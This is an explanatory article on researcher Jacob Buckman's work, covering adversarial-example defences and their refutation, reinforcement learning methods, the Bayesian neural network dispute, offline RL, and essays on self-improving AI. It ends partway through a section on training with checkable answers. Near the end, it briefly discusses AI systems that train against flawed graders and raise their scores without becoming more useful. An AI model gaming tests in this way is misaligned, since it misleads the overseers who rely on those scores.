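# Jacob Buckman: research career, public essays and the founding of Manifest AI

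## Education and Google Brain: adversarial examples and reinforcement learning, to 2019

Jacob Buckman is a machine learning researcher and the chief executive of Manifest AI, a research company he founded with Carles Gelada in 2023. He has worked on defences for image classifiers, on reinforcement learning, and on replacements for part of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current AI chatbots. He also writes essays about how to do research and what to expect from AI. The bibliographic listing *Jacob Buckman* includes at least 12 of his papers from 2016 to 2025.

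According to *Jacob Buckman*, a speaker biography from Deep Tech Week, Buckman earned bachelor's and master's degrees from Carnegie Mellon University, worked at Google Brain (Google's deep learning research group at the time), did doctoral study at McGill University and Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, and then went on to Manifest AI. The biography gives a year only for Manifest AI. In *Tensorflow*, a tutorial for programmers, Buckman (2018) wrote that he had joined Google's AI residency, a training programme for new researchers, in the summer of 2017.

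The biography also lists Microsoft Research among his earlier employers but gives no date, role or project. His 2018 papers on language models and on reinforcement learning list only Carnegie Mellon and Google as affiliations. He may have worked at Microsoft at another time, but the biography is weak evidence that he did.

### Neural networks, and a tutorial for his former self

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Programmers do not pick the weights by hand. They collect training data, often examples paired with correct answers, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to those answers. Buckman's tutorial breaks the procedure into four steps, which a program repeats many thousands of times:

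1. Fetch an input and its true output.
2. Compute a guess from the input and the current weights.
3. Compute a "loss", a number that measures how far the guess missed.
4. Shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The direction in step 4 comes from the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Buckman's example has only two weights, the slope and intercept of a straight line. His program picks a secret line at random, trains on 100,000 points from it, and ends with a slope of 0.3519 and an intercept of 0.3242, both correct to four decimal places.

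The tutorial is about TensorFlow, Google's software library for building neural networks, which Buckman had never used before the residency and which still confused him months into it. He called the post a "message-in-a-bottle to my former self". He thought newcomers went wrong by treating TensorFlow as an ordinary extension of the Python programming language. At the time, a line of TensorFlow code in Python that added 2 and 3 only stored an instruction in a plan of calculations. To get 5, the programmer had to open a "session" and run the plan.

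He teaches this by building the plan up one piece at a time, repeatedly running code that crashes so that the reader sees the error message before learning the concept that explains it. The tone is chatty, with a Shakespeare pun about computer memory, but the advice is blunt: he tells readers to avoid TensorFlow's own mechanism for sharing variables and keep track of them in their code instead. He leaves out recipes for particular tasks, which other guides already had, and explains the few underlying ideas.

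### A language model that reads in chunks

Buckman's research at Carnegie Mellon dealt with language models, neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text. Such a model calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying together the probability of each word given the words before it. *Neural Lattice Language Models* (Buckman and Neubig, 2018) addresses a weakness in this approach. "Rock and roll" is a genre of music, but a model that processes the phrase as three separate words has to derive that meaning from words that don't individually contain it. Always treating the phrase as a single unit would also be wrong, because "rock" sometimes just means a rock.

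Their solution was to have the model add up the probabilities of every way of cutting the sentence into chunks. Scoring each segmentation separately would take too much computation, since a 20-word sentence has 524,288 of them if chunks can have any length. But many segmentations begin the same way, so the model can calculate the shared part once. The probability of reaching a given point in the sentence is the sum, over every chunk that could end there, of the probability of reaching the chunk's start times the probability of the chunk. A 20-word sentence then requires scoring at most 210 chunks.

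A remaining difficulty was that the networks of the time carried forward a state, a stored summary of earlier input, which depended on how that input had been segmented. Buckman and Neubig tried several approximations, including one that blended the states from competing segmentations in proportion to their probabilities.

Buckman and Neubig measured the result by perplexity, which falls as a model gives higher probability to the text that actually comes next. A Chinese model with multi-character chunks improved on a character-by-character baseline by 20.94 percent. An English model that could also hold several meanings for one word improved on a word-level baseline by 9.95 percent. One would expect chunking to help most in Chinese, which puts no spaces between words. They published the work in the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* and noted in a footnote that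 Buckman was now at Google.

### Thermometer encoding and its refutation

At Google he turned to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that a model misclassifies them. An altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person. Training uses the gradient to adjust the network's weights and lower the loss. An attacker with full access to the network can find the alteration by keeping the weights fixed and using the gradient to change the pixels in whatever direction raises the loss.

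Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had argued in 2014 that this works because neural networks behave in a largely linear way, with an output that is roughly a weighted sum of the inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and if an attacker changes each one slightly in its most harmful direction, the small effects add up. If so, a defence should break the linearity. Buckman, Roy and colleagues, including Goodfellow, proposed doing this where the image enters the network in *Thermometer Encoding*, a paper for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

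An ordinary network receives a pixel's brightness as a single number, such as 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. A ten-level thermometer encoding replaces that number with ten bits, one for each of the thresholds 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. A bit is 1 if the brightness exceeds its threshold. Because 0.66 exceeds six of the thresholds, its code is 1111110000. Brighter pixels have longer runs of ones, just as the column in a thermometer is longer at higher temperatures.

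Research in this area commonly limits an attacker to shifting a pixel by at most 0.031. That could raise this pixel's brightness to 0.691, which would leave its code unchanged. A pixel at 0.69 could pass 0.7, which would switch on one more bit. Most small shifts therefore leave the code unchanged and a few flip a bit, so the attacker should no longer be able to add up thousands of tiny effects smoothly.

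Buckman and colleagues tested the encoding on four standard image collections and reported consistently higher accuracy on adversarial examples, with no loss on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the encoding alone kept 50 percent accuracy under attacks that changed each value by up to 0.031. Accuracy was 80 percent when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples until it classifies them correctly.

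*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) refuted the defence the same year. It examined nine defences from that ICLR conference and found that seven, including thermometer encoding, shared a flaw. Ordinary gradient attacks use the gradient to decide which way to change each pixel, but the thermometer code changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Buckman and colleagues knew that these attacks could not run on such codes and had designed their own, but it was comparatively weak and failed to find adversarial examples that still existed.

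The defence's own evaluation already contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples made for a different network cut the accuracy of the 80 percent model to 67 percent. An attacker who can see inside a network has more information than one who cannot, and so should do better. The transferred examples lowered accuracy further than the attack with inside access did, which meant that attack was broken.

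In outline, Athalye and colleagues got a usable gradient by running the network with the real thermometer encoding but computing the gradient through a smoother approximation. With the encoding alone, accuracy fell to 0 percent at the 0.031 limit and 1 percent at about half that limit, no measurable improvement on an undefended network. With the encoding and adversarial training, it fell to 30 percent. The same kind of adversarial training without the encoding held 47 percent, so adding the encoding lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. They attributed this to training against the weak attack, which left the network unable to withstand a stronger one.

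The original measurements were accurate for the attack tested, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80 percent figure when they used it. The mistake was to infer that other attacks would fail because that one did. Most of the other defences in the sample failed the same way, and the new methods defeated six of the seven flawed defences completely and one partly. The mistake is easy to make because a defender has to rule out every attack, and a single one that works is enough to defeat the defence.

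Thermometer encoding did not recover as a defence after this. Adversarial training held up, though with a modest accuracy of 47 percent. The more lasting effect was on method. Athalye and colleagues asked anyone proposing a defence to also attack it, using techniques devised after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

### STEVE: deciding how far ahead to imagine

Buckman's other main project during the residency was in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A value function estimates the total future reward from a given situation or action, usually discounting later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1.

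A common way to learn a value function is to make it agree with itself one step later. Suppose the agent takes an action, receives reward r and lands in a new situation. The training target for the old estimate is then

target = r + γ × (estimated value of the new situation)

The method works, but it is slow because the right-hand side is itself an estimate and starts out wrong. Learning this way can take tens to hundreds of millions of steps of experience, which is tolerable in a video game but infeasible on most real robots.

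One remedy is to also learn a model of the environment, a network that predicts what happens after each action. The agent can then simulate a few steps ahead (a "rollout"), add up the predicted rewards, and use the value function only at the end. Vladimir Feinberg and colleagues had introduced this method earlier in 2018 as model-based value expansion, or MVE. Longer rollouts give better targets if the model is perfect, but an imperfect model's errors compound with each step, so researchers have to choose the length by hand for every task. Feinberg's group used ten steps for a simulated running cheetah but had to drop to three for a two-legged walker.

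*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (Buckman, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) automated the choice of rollout length. Its method, STEVE, computes a target for every rollout length from zero up to a maximum and blends them, giving more weight to the lengths whose estimates look reliable.

STEVE judges reliability using ensembles, groups of networks that do the same job but have different starting weights and train on different samples of the data. It keeps four networks to predict the next situation, four to predict reward and four value functions. Combining them in every possible way gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 estimates of the same quantity for each rollout length. These estimates should be close together where the training data are enough to determine the answer, and more spread out where they are not. STEVE measures the spread by the variance of the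 64 estimates and weights each length's average estimate by one divided by that variance.

If rollouts of zero, one and two steps give average estimates of 10, 12 and 20, with variances of 1, 2 and 10, their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, which sum to 1.6. The combined target is (10 × 1 + 12 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1) / 1.6 = 18 / 1.6 = 11.25. A plain mean would be higher, at 14, because it gives equal weight to the estimate that the ensemble agrees on least. The weights are recalculated for each piece of experience, so a long rollout can count heavily in a familiar situation and hardly at all in an unfamiliar one.

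STEVE's weighting has a statistical justification. The expected squared error of a blended estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, the amount by which it is wrong on average. If the candidate estimates are independent, weighting each by one over its variance gives the blend the smallest possible variance. But the candidates are not really independent, and Buckman and colleagues admit that the formula ignores bias, because they could not find a dependable way to estimate it. When four networks share the same mistake, their estimates agree, and STEVE gives the mistake a large weight because it uses agreement as its measure of confidence.

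Buckman and colleagues tested STEVE on a toy problem in which an agent walks along a chain of 101 positions to a reward at the end. With a perfect model of the chain, both MVE and STEVE learned the values from a fifth of the experience that one-step learning needed. When the researchers altered the model so that it predicted a jump to a random position one time in ten, MVE's estimates diverged, but STEVE's converged to the right answer, still about twice as fast as one-step learning.

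The main experiments used simulated bodies that had to learn to walk or run. The baselines were DDPG, a standard algorithm that learns no model of the environment, and DDPG with MVE added. STEVE matched or beat both on every task, and Buckman and colleagues reported that it needed an order of magnitude less experience than model-free methods. On the hardest tasks, which included several humanoid bodies and a two-legged walker on rough ground, only STEVE learned much within five million frames. It was also competitive in hours of computing. On two humanoid tasks it learned faster than either baseline, though it used a second graphics processor to train its model and the baselines did not. The ensembles are needed only during training, since the finished agent uses only its policy.

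To test whether the weighting or just the extra networks explained the improvement, Buckman and colleagues kept the ensembles and changed the weights, for instance to a plain average or to a fixed decay with rollout length. On the humanoid task, these variants improved quickly at first but then fell behind ordinary DDPG. This is decent evidence that the weighting mattered, although it comes from a single task with two runs per variant.

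The conference, now called NeurIPS, accepted the paper, and Buckman and colleagues presented it there as a talk, a format given to a small share of accepted papers. NIPS (2018) also published reports from the three referees, who reviewed the paper favourably and asked good questions. One referee was uneasy about the missing bias term, wanted at least some idea of its size, and thought the amount of computation the method required might limit how many people would use it.

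The third referee pointed out that STEVE scored far higher than DDPG on the most complex humanoid task, even though it had almost stopped using its model. Its weights had moved almost entirely to the zero-step estimate early in training, so it should have behaved much like DDPG. Buckman and colleagues interpreted the shift as the method working as intended, setting the model aside where the environment was too hard to predict. That explains the weights but not the higher score. They later reported signs that STEVE reduces the known tendency of value functions to overestimate, and averaging four value functions might do some of that without rollouts. None of the variants they describe is DDPG with an ensemble of value functions and no model, which would have separated the effect of the ensemble from that of the model.

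The same referee suspected an error in the formula for a training trick that the MVE baseline relied on, and pointed out that a faulty implementation could explain why MVE did so badly. The published appendix gives each imagined step its own target, which resolves the complaint about the formula. Buckman and colleagues had re-implemented every baseline, so the size of STEVE's lead over MVE still depends on their code, though its lead over plain DDPG does not depend on that trick.

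Other researchers took the approach further. *Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-based Value Expansion* (2019) cites STEVE and also addresses untrustworthy rollouts. According to its abstract, earlier methods still trailed the best model-free algorithms in some difficult settings. Its method, RAVE, also runs an ensemble of models, but instead of blending estimates according to their reliability, as STEVE does, it uses the low end of the plausible range, so that uncertainty counts against an action. Buckman applied the same kind of caution in his doctoral work with Gelada on agents that have to learn from a fixed set of recorded experience.

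## Doctoral research at Mila and the collaboration with Carles Gelada

Buckman's doctoral research was on offline reinforcement learning, which means learning from recorded experience alone. The *Students* page on Marc Bellemare's website lists Bellemare and Doina Precup as his supervisors. According to the site's *Research* page, Bellemare holds a research chair at Mila and supervises students at McGill as an adjunct.

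Buckman probably moved to Montreal between June 2019, when a paper gave his affiliation as the Center for Language and Speech Processing at Johns Hopkins University, and September 2020, when another gave Mila and McGill. He may never have finished his PhD. Deep Tech Week reports only that he "pursued" one, and Bellemare's page still lists him among current students, though he has run Manifest AI since 2023. The page has no date, but it places a former student at Periodic Labs, a company founded in 2025, so it must have been updated that year or later.

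Carles Gelada worked at Google Brain in 2018 and 2019 and had moved to OpenAI by September 2020. At Google he helped build *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), a set of compact, reliable versions of well-known reinforcement learning agents for other researchers to modify.

He also worked on agents that learn from experience collected by a different policy. Such an agent gets too many examples of situations the other policy preferred and too few of those its own policy would reach, which can make its value estimates grow without limit. Gelada and Bellemare (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift*, corrected the mismatch by weighting each update. If the agent's policy would reach a situation twice as often as the other policy did, updates from that situation count double. The agent has to learn these weights too, and the existing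 method for learning them was potentially unstable and hard to combine with neural networks. Gelada and Bellemare made it more stable by pulling every weight part of the way towards 1, the correct weight when the two policies behave alike. They reported gains on five Atari games.

### DeepMDP: a compact description of a game

An Atari screen contains 33,600 pixel values, but an agent can play Pong knowing only the positions and velocities of two paddles and a ball. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), whose co-authors also included Buckman and Bellemare, presented a way to learn such a compact description and proved guarantees about its quality. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). "MDP" stands for Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an environment in terms of situations, actions, rewards and the probabilities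 of what happens next.

An encoder network turns each screen into a short list of numbers, its latent representation. Two further networks take that list and an action as input. One predicts the reward and the other predicts the latent representation of the next screen. Training lowers two losses:

- The reward loss is the gap between the predicted reward and the real one.
- The transition loss is the distance between the predicted latent representation and the one the encoder produces from the next screen.

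Neither loss requires the network to reproduce pixels, so the encoder can discard anything irrelevant to present or future rewards. In the game Asteroids, for example, the asteroids' colours vary at random and don't affect play.

On its own, the transition loss can be minimised by a useless encoder that outputs zeros for every screen, which makes the next representation perfectly predictable. The reward loss penalises this solution because no network can predict different rewards from identical inputs. Even so, the encoder tended to reach it early in training and took some time to move away from it.

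The main guarantee limits the error in any value calculated with the learned model:

error ≤ (reward loss + γ × K × transition loss) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount on later rewards and K is the steepest rate at which value changes as the latent representation changes. If γ is 0.9, K is 1, the reward loss is 0.01 and the transition loss is 0.02, the error is at most (0.01 + 0.018) / 0.1 = 0.28. This is small, because total value can reach 10 if each reward lies between 0 and 1. The sum is divided by 1 − γ because the model can make a small mistake at every future step. Two screens with the same latent representation therefore differ in value by at most twice this bound, or 0.56. If both losses are zero, the encoder never gives the same representation to situations that differ in value.

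The simplest version of these results uses the worst loss over every situation and action, which nobody can measure in a large game. Gelada and colleagues proved another version for the average loss over the situations a policy visits. A network can be trained to lower this average, but it guarantees little about situations the policy rarely reaches. Both versions need value to change smoothly with the latent representation. To get this smoothness, Gelada and colleagues assume that similar representations cannot lead to wildly different futures, which they acknowledge is a relatively strong assumption. In Pong, for example, a tiny difference in the position of a paddle can decide a point.

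The researchers first tried the method on a toy environment in which an agent runs clockwise around a ring-shaped track. The encoder reduced each 32-by-32-pixel image to two numbers and recovered the agent's position on the track. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input, produced a much less meaningful map even when its reconstructions were nearly perfect. When the researchers added three identical copies of the track, DeepMDP's representation correctly left out almost all information about which copy the agent was on, since the choice of track had no effect on reward.

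For the Atari tests they added the two losses to C51, an established agent that predicts a probability distribution over future reward. The combined agent improved on plain C51 in nearly all of 60 games, with three runs per game. Predicting the next latent representation worked better than reconstructing the current screen or predicting the next screen. This is good evidence that the losses help an agent learn, but weaker evidence for the theory, because the encoder also learned from C51's own loss, the results depended heavily on the design of the transition network, and the agent never used its model to plan. The theory's bounds also apply to models that predict situations directly, without compressing them first, like the one in STEVE.

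### The dispute over Bayesian neural networks

STEVE had measured uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble. A Bayesian neural network represents it with a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. The distribution before any data arrive is called the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each setting by the likelihood, which is the probability of the training data under that setting, and rescales the results to sum to 1, giving the posterior. To make a prediction, the network averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by their posterior probability. If plausible settings disagree about an input, the averaged prediction is uncertain.

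Gelada and Buckman were interested in this because they thought an agent could only learn from little experience if it took its own uncertainty into account. They doubted that Bayesian networks could supply it. Gelada wrote on Twitter that such networks made no sense, and about a month later, in January 2020, the two published a full argument, *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks*, on Buckman's website. It runs as follows:

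1. Take a set of correctly labelled examples, and add some more examples with deliberately wrong labels.
2. A large network can fit the whole corrupted set perfectly, as Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2017. The resulting network is right on every original example and wrong on the added ones.
3. A network that has learned the true rule is also right on every original example. The original data therefore have a likelihood of 1 under both networks.
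4. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the same likelihood, so the ratio between the two networks stays where the prior put it.

The posterior keeps the prior's odds between the two networks, whether those are 100 to 1 in favour of the good one or even. If they are even, the Bayesian average gives equal weight to both networks' predictions on inputs where they disagree. More data of the same kind doesn't solve this, because for any training set one can build another bad network that fits all of it. Gelada and Buckman called a prior that gives similar probability to good and bad fits "generalization-agnostic".

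That much is a matter of logic, but whether real Bayesian networks have such priors is an empirical question, and their case here was weaker. Practitioners usually draw each weight from a bell curve, which gives similar probability to nearby settings. Training moves the weights only slightly from their starting point, whether the labels are correct or corrupted. They argued that good and bad settings should therefore lie close together and have similar prior probability. This step has a gap, because a prior can give two individual settings the same probability and still favour good functions overall if many more settings produce them.

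They also had to explain why Bayesian networks seemed to work in practice. The posterior of a large network can only be approximated, and they suggested that the approximations might give reasonable answers because they were far from the true posterior. They called this "pure speculation". They argued more firmly that anyone who says a Bayesian network gives good uncertainty estimates is also saying that its prior is good, and should offer evidence for that.

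The exchange became heated. Gelada and Buckman complained that senior researchers had attacked Gelada personally in front of tens of thousands of people, and said this would discourage young researchers from criticising a field's foundations. They later replaced the essay with an updated version and added a warning to the old one that it might anger Bayesians.

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, had already answered the Twitter claim, and he developed his answer in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020), dated 11 January. He thought the critics were focusing on the wrong part of the method, and that the distinctive feature of a Bayesian approach is marginalization, which means averaging over all settings of the weights. Ordinary training picks one setting, although many others fit the data equally well and make different predictions.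 Averaging these predictions should improve accuracy and make the network less overconfident.

Wilson argued that a vague prior over weights need not be a vague prior over the functions those weights compute. A convolutional network, the usual design for images, applies the same small filters across the whole picture, so it favours some functions over others before it has processed any data. This bias helps to explain why ordinary training generalises, and a Bayesian network of the same design has the same bias.

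Gelada and Buckman had also pointed out that simple ensembles consistently beat Bayesian networks. Wilson used this as evidence for the Bayesian approach, arguing that an ensemble is a rough version of the Bayesian average because it averages several networks that each fit the data. He made the argument again in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, where he asked researchers to stop describing ensembles as a "non-Bayesian" competitor.

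Marginalization alone does not answer the essay, though. Averaging over networks that fit the data is useful only if the good ones together outweigh the bad ones, which the critics had questioned. Wilson's reply therefore depends on the preferences built into the architecture. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* describes some evidence for Wilson's view, indicating that networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions, though Mingard's measure of simplicity differs considerably from the standard theoretical one.

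In *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Florian Wenzel and colleagues tested the posterior itself in larger experiments and found that it predicted worse than ordinary training. Results improved when they made the posterior "cold", concentrating it more tightly on the best-fitting weights than Bayes' rule allows. They suspected that the prior was at fault. When they drew image classifiers at random from a standard prior, each tended to put almost all images into just a few classes. This seemed to support Gelada and Buckman.

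In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Pavel Izmailov, Wilson and colleagues used hundreds of specialised chips to approximate the posterior far more closely. Their Bayesian networks outperformed both ordinarily trained networks and ensembles on standard tests. They traced most of the benefit of cold posteriors to data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image) and found that the choice of prior over weights made little difference. This counts heavily against the essay's speculation, because a closer approximation should have made the predictions worse if common priors could not distinguish good fits from bad ones.

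However, the same networks did surprisingly badly on test images that differed from the training images, for example through added noise. A second paper by Izmailov and colleagues that year explained why. If a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it have no effect on the fit, so their posterior is the same as their prior. These weights keep random values, which distort the prediction when that pixel is not black. Gelada and Buckman had warned that the prior would determine the result where the data provide no information.

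Their demand for evidence about priors has therefore held up better than their guess that the usual priors were useless. Researchers did not give up on the method, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a compelling extension of conventional networks. But adoption has been slow, and the usual complaint is that the method takes too much computation to run on large networks.

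### Pessimism when the data are fixed

Reliable uncertainty estimates matter most to an agent that cannot check its guesses. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that overrates an action will try it, get a poor reward and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot do this because it learns from a fixed dataset. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) analyses the consequences for offline reinforcement learning, which it calls "fixed-dataset policy optimization".

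Suppose the records contain 1,000 trials of one action, with an average reward of 0.6, and a single trial of each of 100 bad actions, which give a reward of 1.0 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The chance that at least one bad action was rewarded in its trial is 1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.99 percent. A naive method picks the action with the highest recorded average, so it will almost certainly choose one of these and then receive an average reward of 0.1. More trials of the good action would not help, because the error is in the estimates of the bad ones. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse: the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value was overestimated.

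The paper's central theorem expresses this as a limit on regret, the value lost by choosing on the basis of estimates. Regret is at most the sum of two quantities:

- For each option, add its shortfall from the best option to the amount by which its estimate is too low. Take the smallest result.
- Take the largest amount by which any option's estimate is too high.

The first quantity is small if at least one good policy has a fair estimate. The second is small only if the method doesn't greatly overestimate any policy, which is hard to ensure because real problems have vastly more possible policies than data points. Buckman and colleagues add that most possible policies are bad, so a policy chosen because of an inflated estimate will probably be bad too.

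Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty before choosing. A simple penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of trials. The action with 1,000 trials loses about 0.03 and scores 0.57. An action tried once with a reward of 1.0 loses 1 and scores 0, so the agent now picks the well-tested action. The drawback is that the agent would pass over the action tried once even if it really did give a reward of 1.0 every time.

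In problems with many steps, the method subtracts the penalty at every step, so a plan that passes through several poorly recorded situations accumulates several penalties. A setting α between 0 and 1 controls how much of the penalty applies. In the guarantee, the term for the most uncertain policy is multiplied by 1 − α, so it vanishes at full pessimism (α = 1), while the good policy's uncertainty is multiplied by 1 + α. The best α is usually between 0 and 1.

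Most deep learning methods of the time instead penalised a policy for departing from the behaviour in the records, however much evidence there was about the alternatives. Buckman and colleagues called these methods "proximal". For example, in a million records of one situation, the old policy might have chosen action A 90 percent of the time and B 10 percent, with B doing better. With 100,000 trials of B, the 1/√n penalty is about 0.003, so an uncertainty-aware agent switches to B. A proximal agent is still penalised for moving away from A, and the penalty would be the same with a billion records, so the agent is not guaranteed to find the best policy even with unlimited data.

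Proximal methods also share a weakness with imitation. Adding a lot of random behaviour to a few expert demonstrations makes an agent that copies the average behaviour perform worse, while an uncertainty-aware agent can still pick out what the experts did. The paper shows that a proximal penalty is an uncertainty penalty that uses the crudest possible estimate, treating every departure from the recorded behaviour as maximally uncertain. Any tighter estimate would be better, but Buckman and colleagues thought the crude one was the only one yet computable for neural networks, which is consistent with their view of Bayesian networks.

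They tested the theory first on a gridworld, a board small enough to keep a separate estimate for every square. In one experiment they used 2,000 recorded steps and varied the policy that had collected them from random to optimal. In another they increased the data from one step to 200,000. The naive method did well on random data, which covered many actions, and poorly on data from an optimal policy. Imitation did the reverse. The proximal method did somewhat better than imitation but did not reach the best policy as the data grew. The uncertainty-aware method did best.

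The neural network experiments used 500,000 recorded steps from each of four games in MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. The pessimistic agent, which used a proximal method, matched a near-optimal policy when that policy had produced the records, and did slightly better when the records were more exploratory. In Freeway it barely beat imitation, although the naive agent came close to optimal on some of the same data. These results support pessimism in general, but the evidence for preferring uncertainty-aware methods to proximal ones comes from the theory and a gridworld experiment. On that basis, Buckman and colleagues advised the field to stop working on proximal methods and predicted that better uncertainty estimates would make them obsolete.

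The field has largely accepted the case for pessimism. In *Offline reinforcement learning*, Kumar and Singh (2021) presented conservative algorithms as a way to open up new applications in areas where collecting data is expensive or unsafe. Ying Jin and colleagues proved in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2021) that, for one standard class of environments, subtracting an uncertainty penalty nearly achieves the best possible worst-case performance.

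Proximal methods have remained useful, however. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Scott Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu matched much more complicated algorithms by adding a simple incentive to copy the recorded actions, and their method became a common baseline. Uncertainty-aware methods also improved. Gaon An and colleagues got strong results that year by using the lowest estimate from an ensemble of value functions, though one version needed up to 500 of them. In *Offline RL Policies Should Be Trained to Be Adaptive* (2022), Dibya Ghosh and colleagues questioned fixed pessimism. They argued that an agent should keep adjusting its behaviour after deployment as it learns which of the plausible environments it is in, since a policy prepared only for the worst one can give up reward in all the others.

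## Essays on research practice and on self-improving AI

Buckman's personal website includes his TensorFlow tutorial, the critique of Bayesian neural networks that he wrote with Gelada, and opinion pieces about the field. Two of the opinion pieces are *Please Commit More Blatant Academic Fraud* and *We Aren't Close To Creating A Rapidly Self-Improving AI*.

### Fraud and weak evidence

Taken literally, the title of the fraud essay asks researchers to cheat more openly. Computer scientists were discussing cheating in 2021, when Michael Littman, a professor at Brown University, wrote in Communications of the ACM about "collusion rings", whose members arrange to review one another's conference papers and recommend them for acceptance. Littman had learned of a junior researcher in computer architecture who may have taken his own life rather than continue taking part in a possible ring. He also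 gave an example from AI but kept the details vague because he thought naming people could do more harm than good. He hoped publicity would put social pressure on colluders and help junior researchers whom senior ones had trapped.

The incentive to collude comes from the weight computer science gives to conferences. Littman explained in Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* that promotion and tenure often depend on presenting at a very good conference, and that these often accept fewer than 20 percent of submissions. He wanted conferences to suspend colluders but did not want universities to fire them, and compared them to students who cheat in class. Three years later, the organisers of the 2024 ICLR conference, working largely with automated scripts, still found evidence of collusion, along with plagiarism and papers submitted to two conferences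 at once. They described these as a handful of cases among more than 7,000 submissions.

Collusion corrupts the selection of papers, although a paper accepted this way may still be correct. Poor experimental practice can lead honest reviewers to accept an honest paper whose conclusion is wrong. Buckman's own work on thermometer encoding is an example, because its evaluation used a weak attack that no script for detecting misconduct would have caught. Stricter policing of fraud would therefore leave a large source of unreliable results in place.

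### What rapid self-improvement would involve

Going by its title, *We Aren't Close To Creating A Rapidly Self-Improving AI* claims only that researchers are not close to building an AI that improves itself too fast for people to react. Someone could accept that and still expect such an AI eventually, expect slower self-improvement soon, or worry about other dangers from AI. The title doesn't show which of these views Buckman holds.

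The idea is much older than current AI. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, points out that for decades this was only theoretical, and no system could plausibly attempt it. The survey separates bounded self-refinement, such as a model revising its own answer, from an open-ended loop in which AI systems design and train their successors. Researchers use similar words for both, though they differ enormously in ambition and risk.

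Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* gives two of the conditions for an explosion. The loop must be closed, so that models can keep producing better models, and it must amplify itself, so that each model brings a bigger improvement than the last. A closed loop can easily fail to amplify; if every generation adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first generation's gain.

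One reason to doubt that the self-improvement loop will amplify is that somebody or something has to supply the model's training data. Buckman's doctoral research is relevant here, although it was about offline reinforcement learning, where an agent needs to know how uncertain its estimates are so that it can avoid poorly tested options. A system that collects its own data needs the same knowledge to seek out what it is uncertain about. If it estimated its uncertainty poorly, it would waste effort on things it already knows and overlook its worst mistakes.

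### Reed's argument from missing data

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in detail that data will prevent a sudden takeoff. He grants that AI may fully automate AI research but denies that an AI superhuman at everything would quickly follow. Reed does not mention Buckman.

He starts by observing that models get good at what they have been able to practise. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the work being done, so training on it is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Reed's examples of such work include closing a funding round and negotiating with the Houthis. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is itself the work.

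The usual answer is that future models will have better "sample efficiency", meaning they will learn more from the same data. Reed replies that this doesn't help if there is no relevant data. That is too strong, since descriptions can help a learner who can also try the task. His example is *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the plan is useless about five minutes into the game. The story shows that preparation can't replace play, but a fast learner might need only a few games to recover, and Reed's opponents expect AI to learn that fast.

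Reed also doubts that AI systems could simulate the practice they lack, for two reasons:

- They could not tell whether they were improving. On SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks, automatic graders accept many solutions that the people who maintain the software would turn down, almost half of those accepted. A system that trained against such a grader could raise its score without becoming more useful.
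- Some of the information does not exist yet. Whether a product is good depends on the choices of millions of customers, and nobody can know those choices until the product is on sale.

The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to improve on its own tests without gaining the abilities those tests are meant to measure. It would have to gain them through slow and expensive use across the economy.

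### Learning from attempts that can be checked

The argument is weakest where a computer can check the answer. Clark (2023), in *AI bootstrapping; LLMs as inventors; Facebook releases a free moderation tool*, described an early method for such cases, called ReST^EM. It has two steps:

1. The model writes many answers to each problem, and a program scores each one right or wrong.
2. The researchers use the scored answers to train the model further. They start each time from the original model, which limits overfitting and drift.

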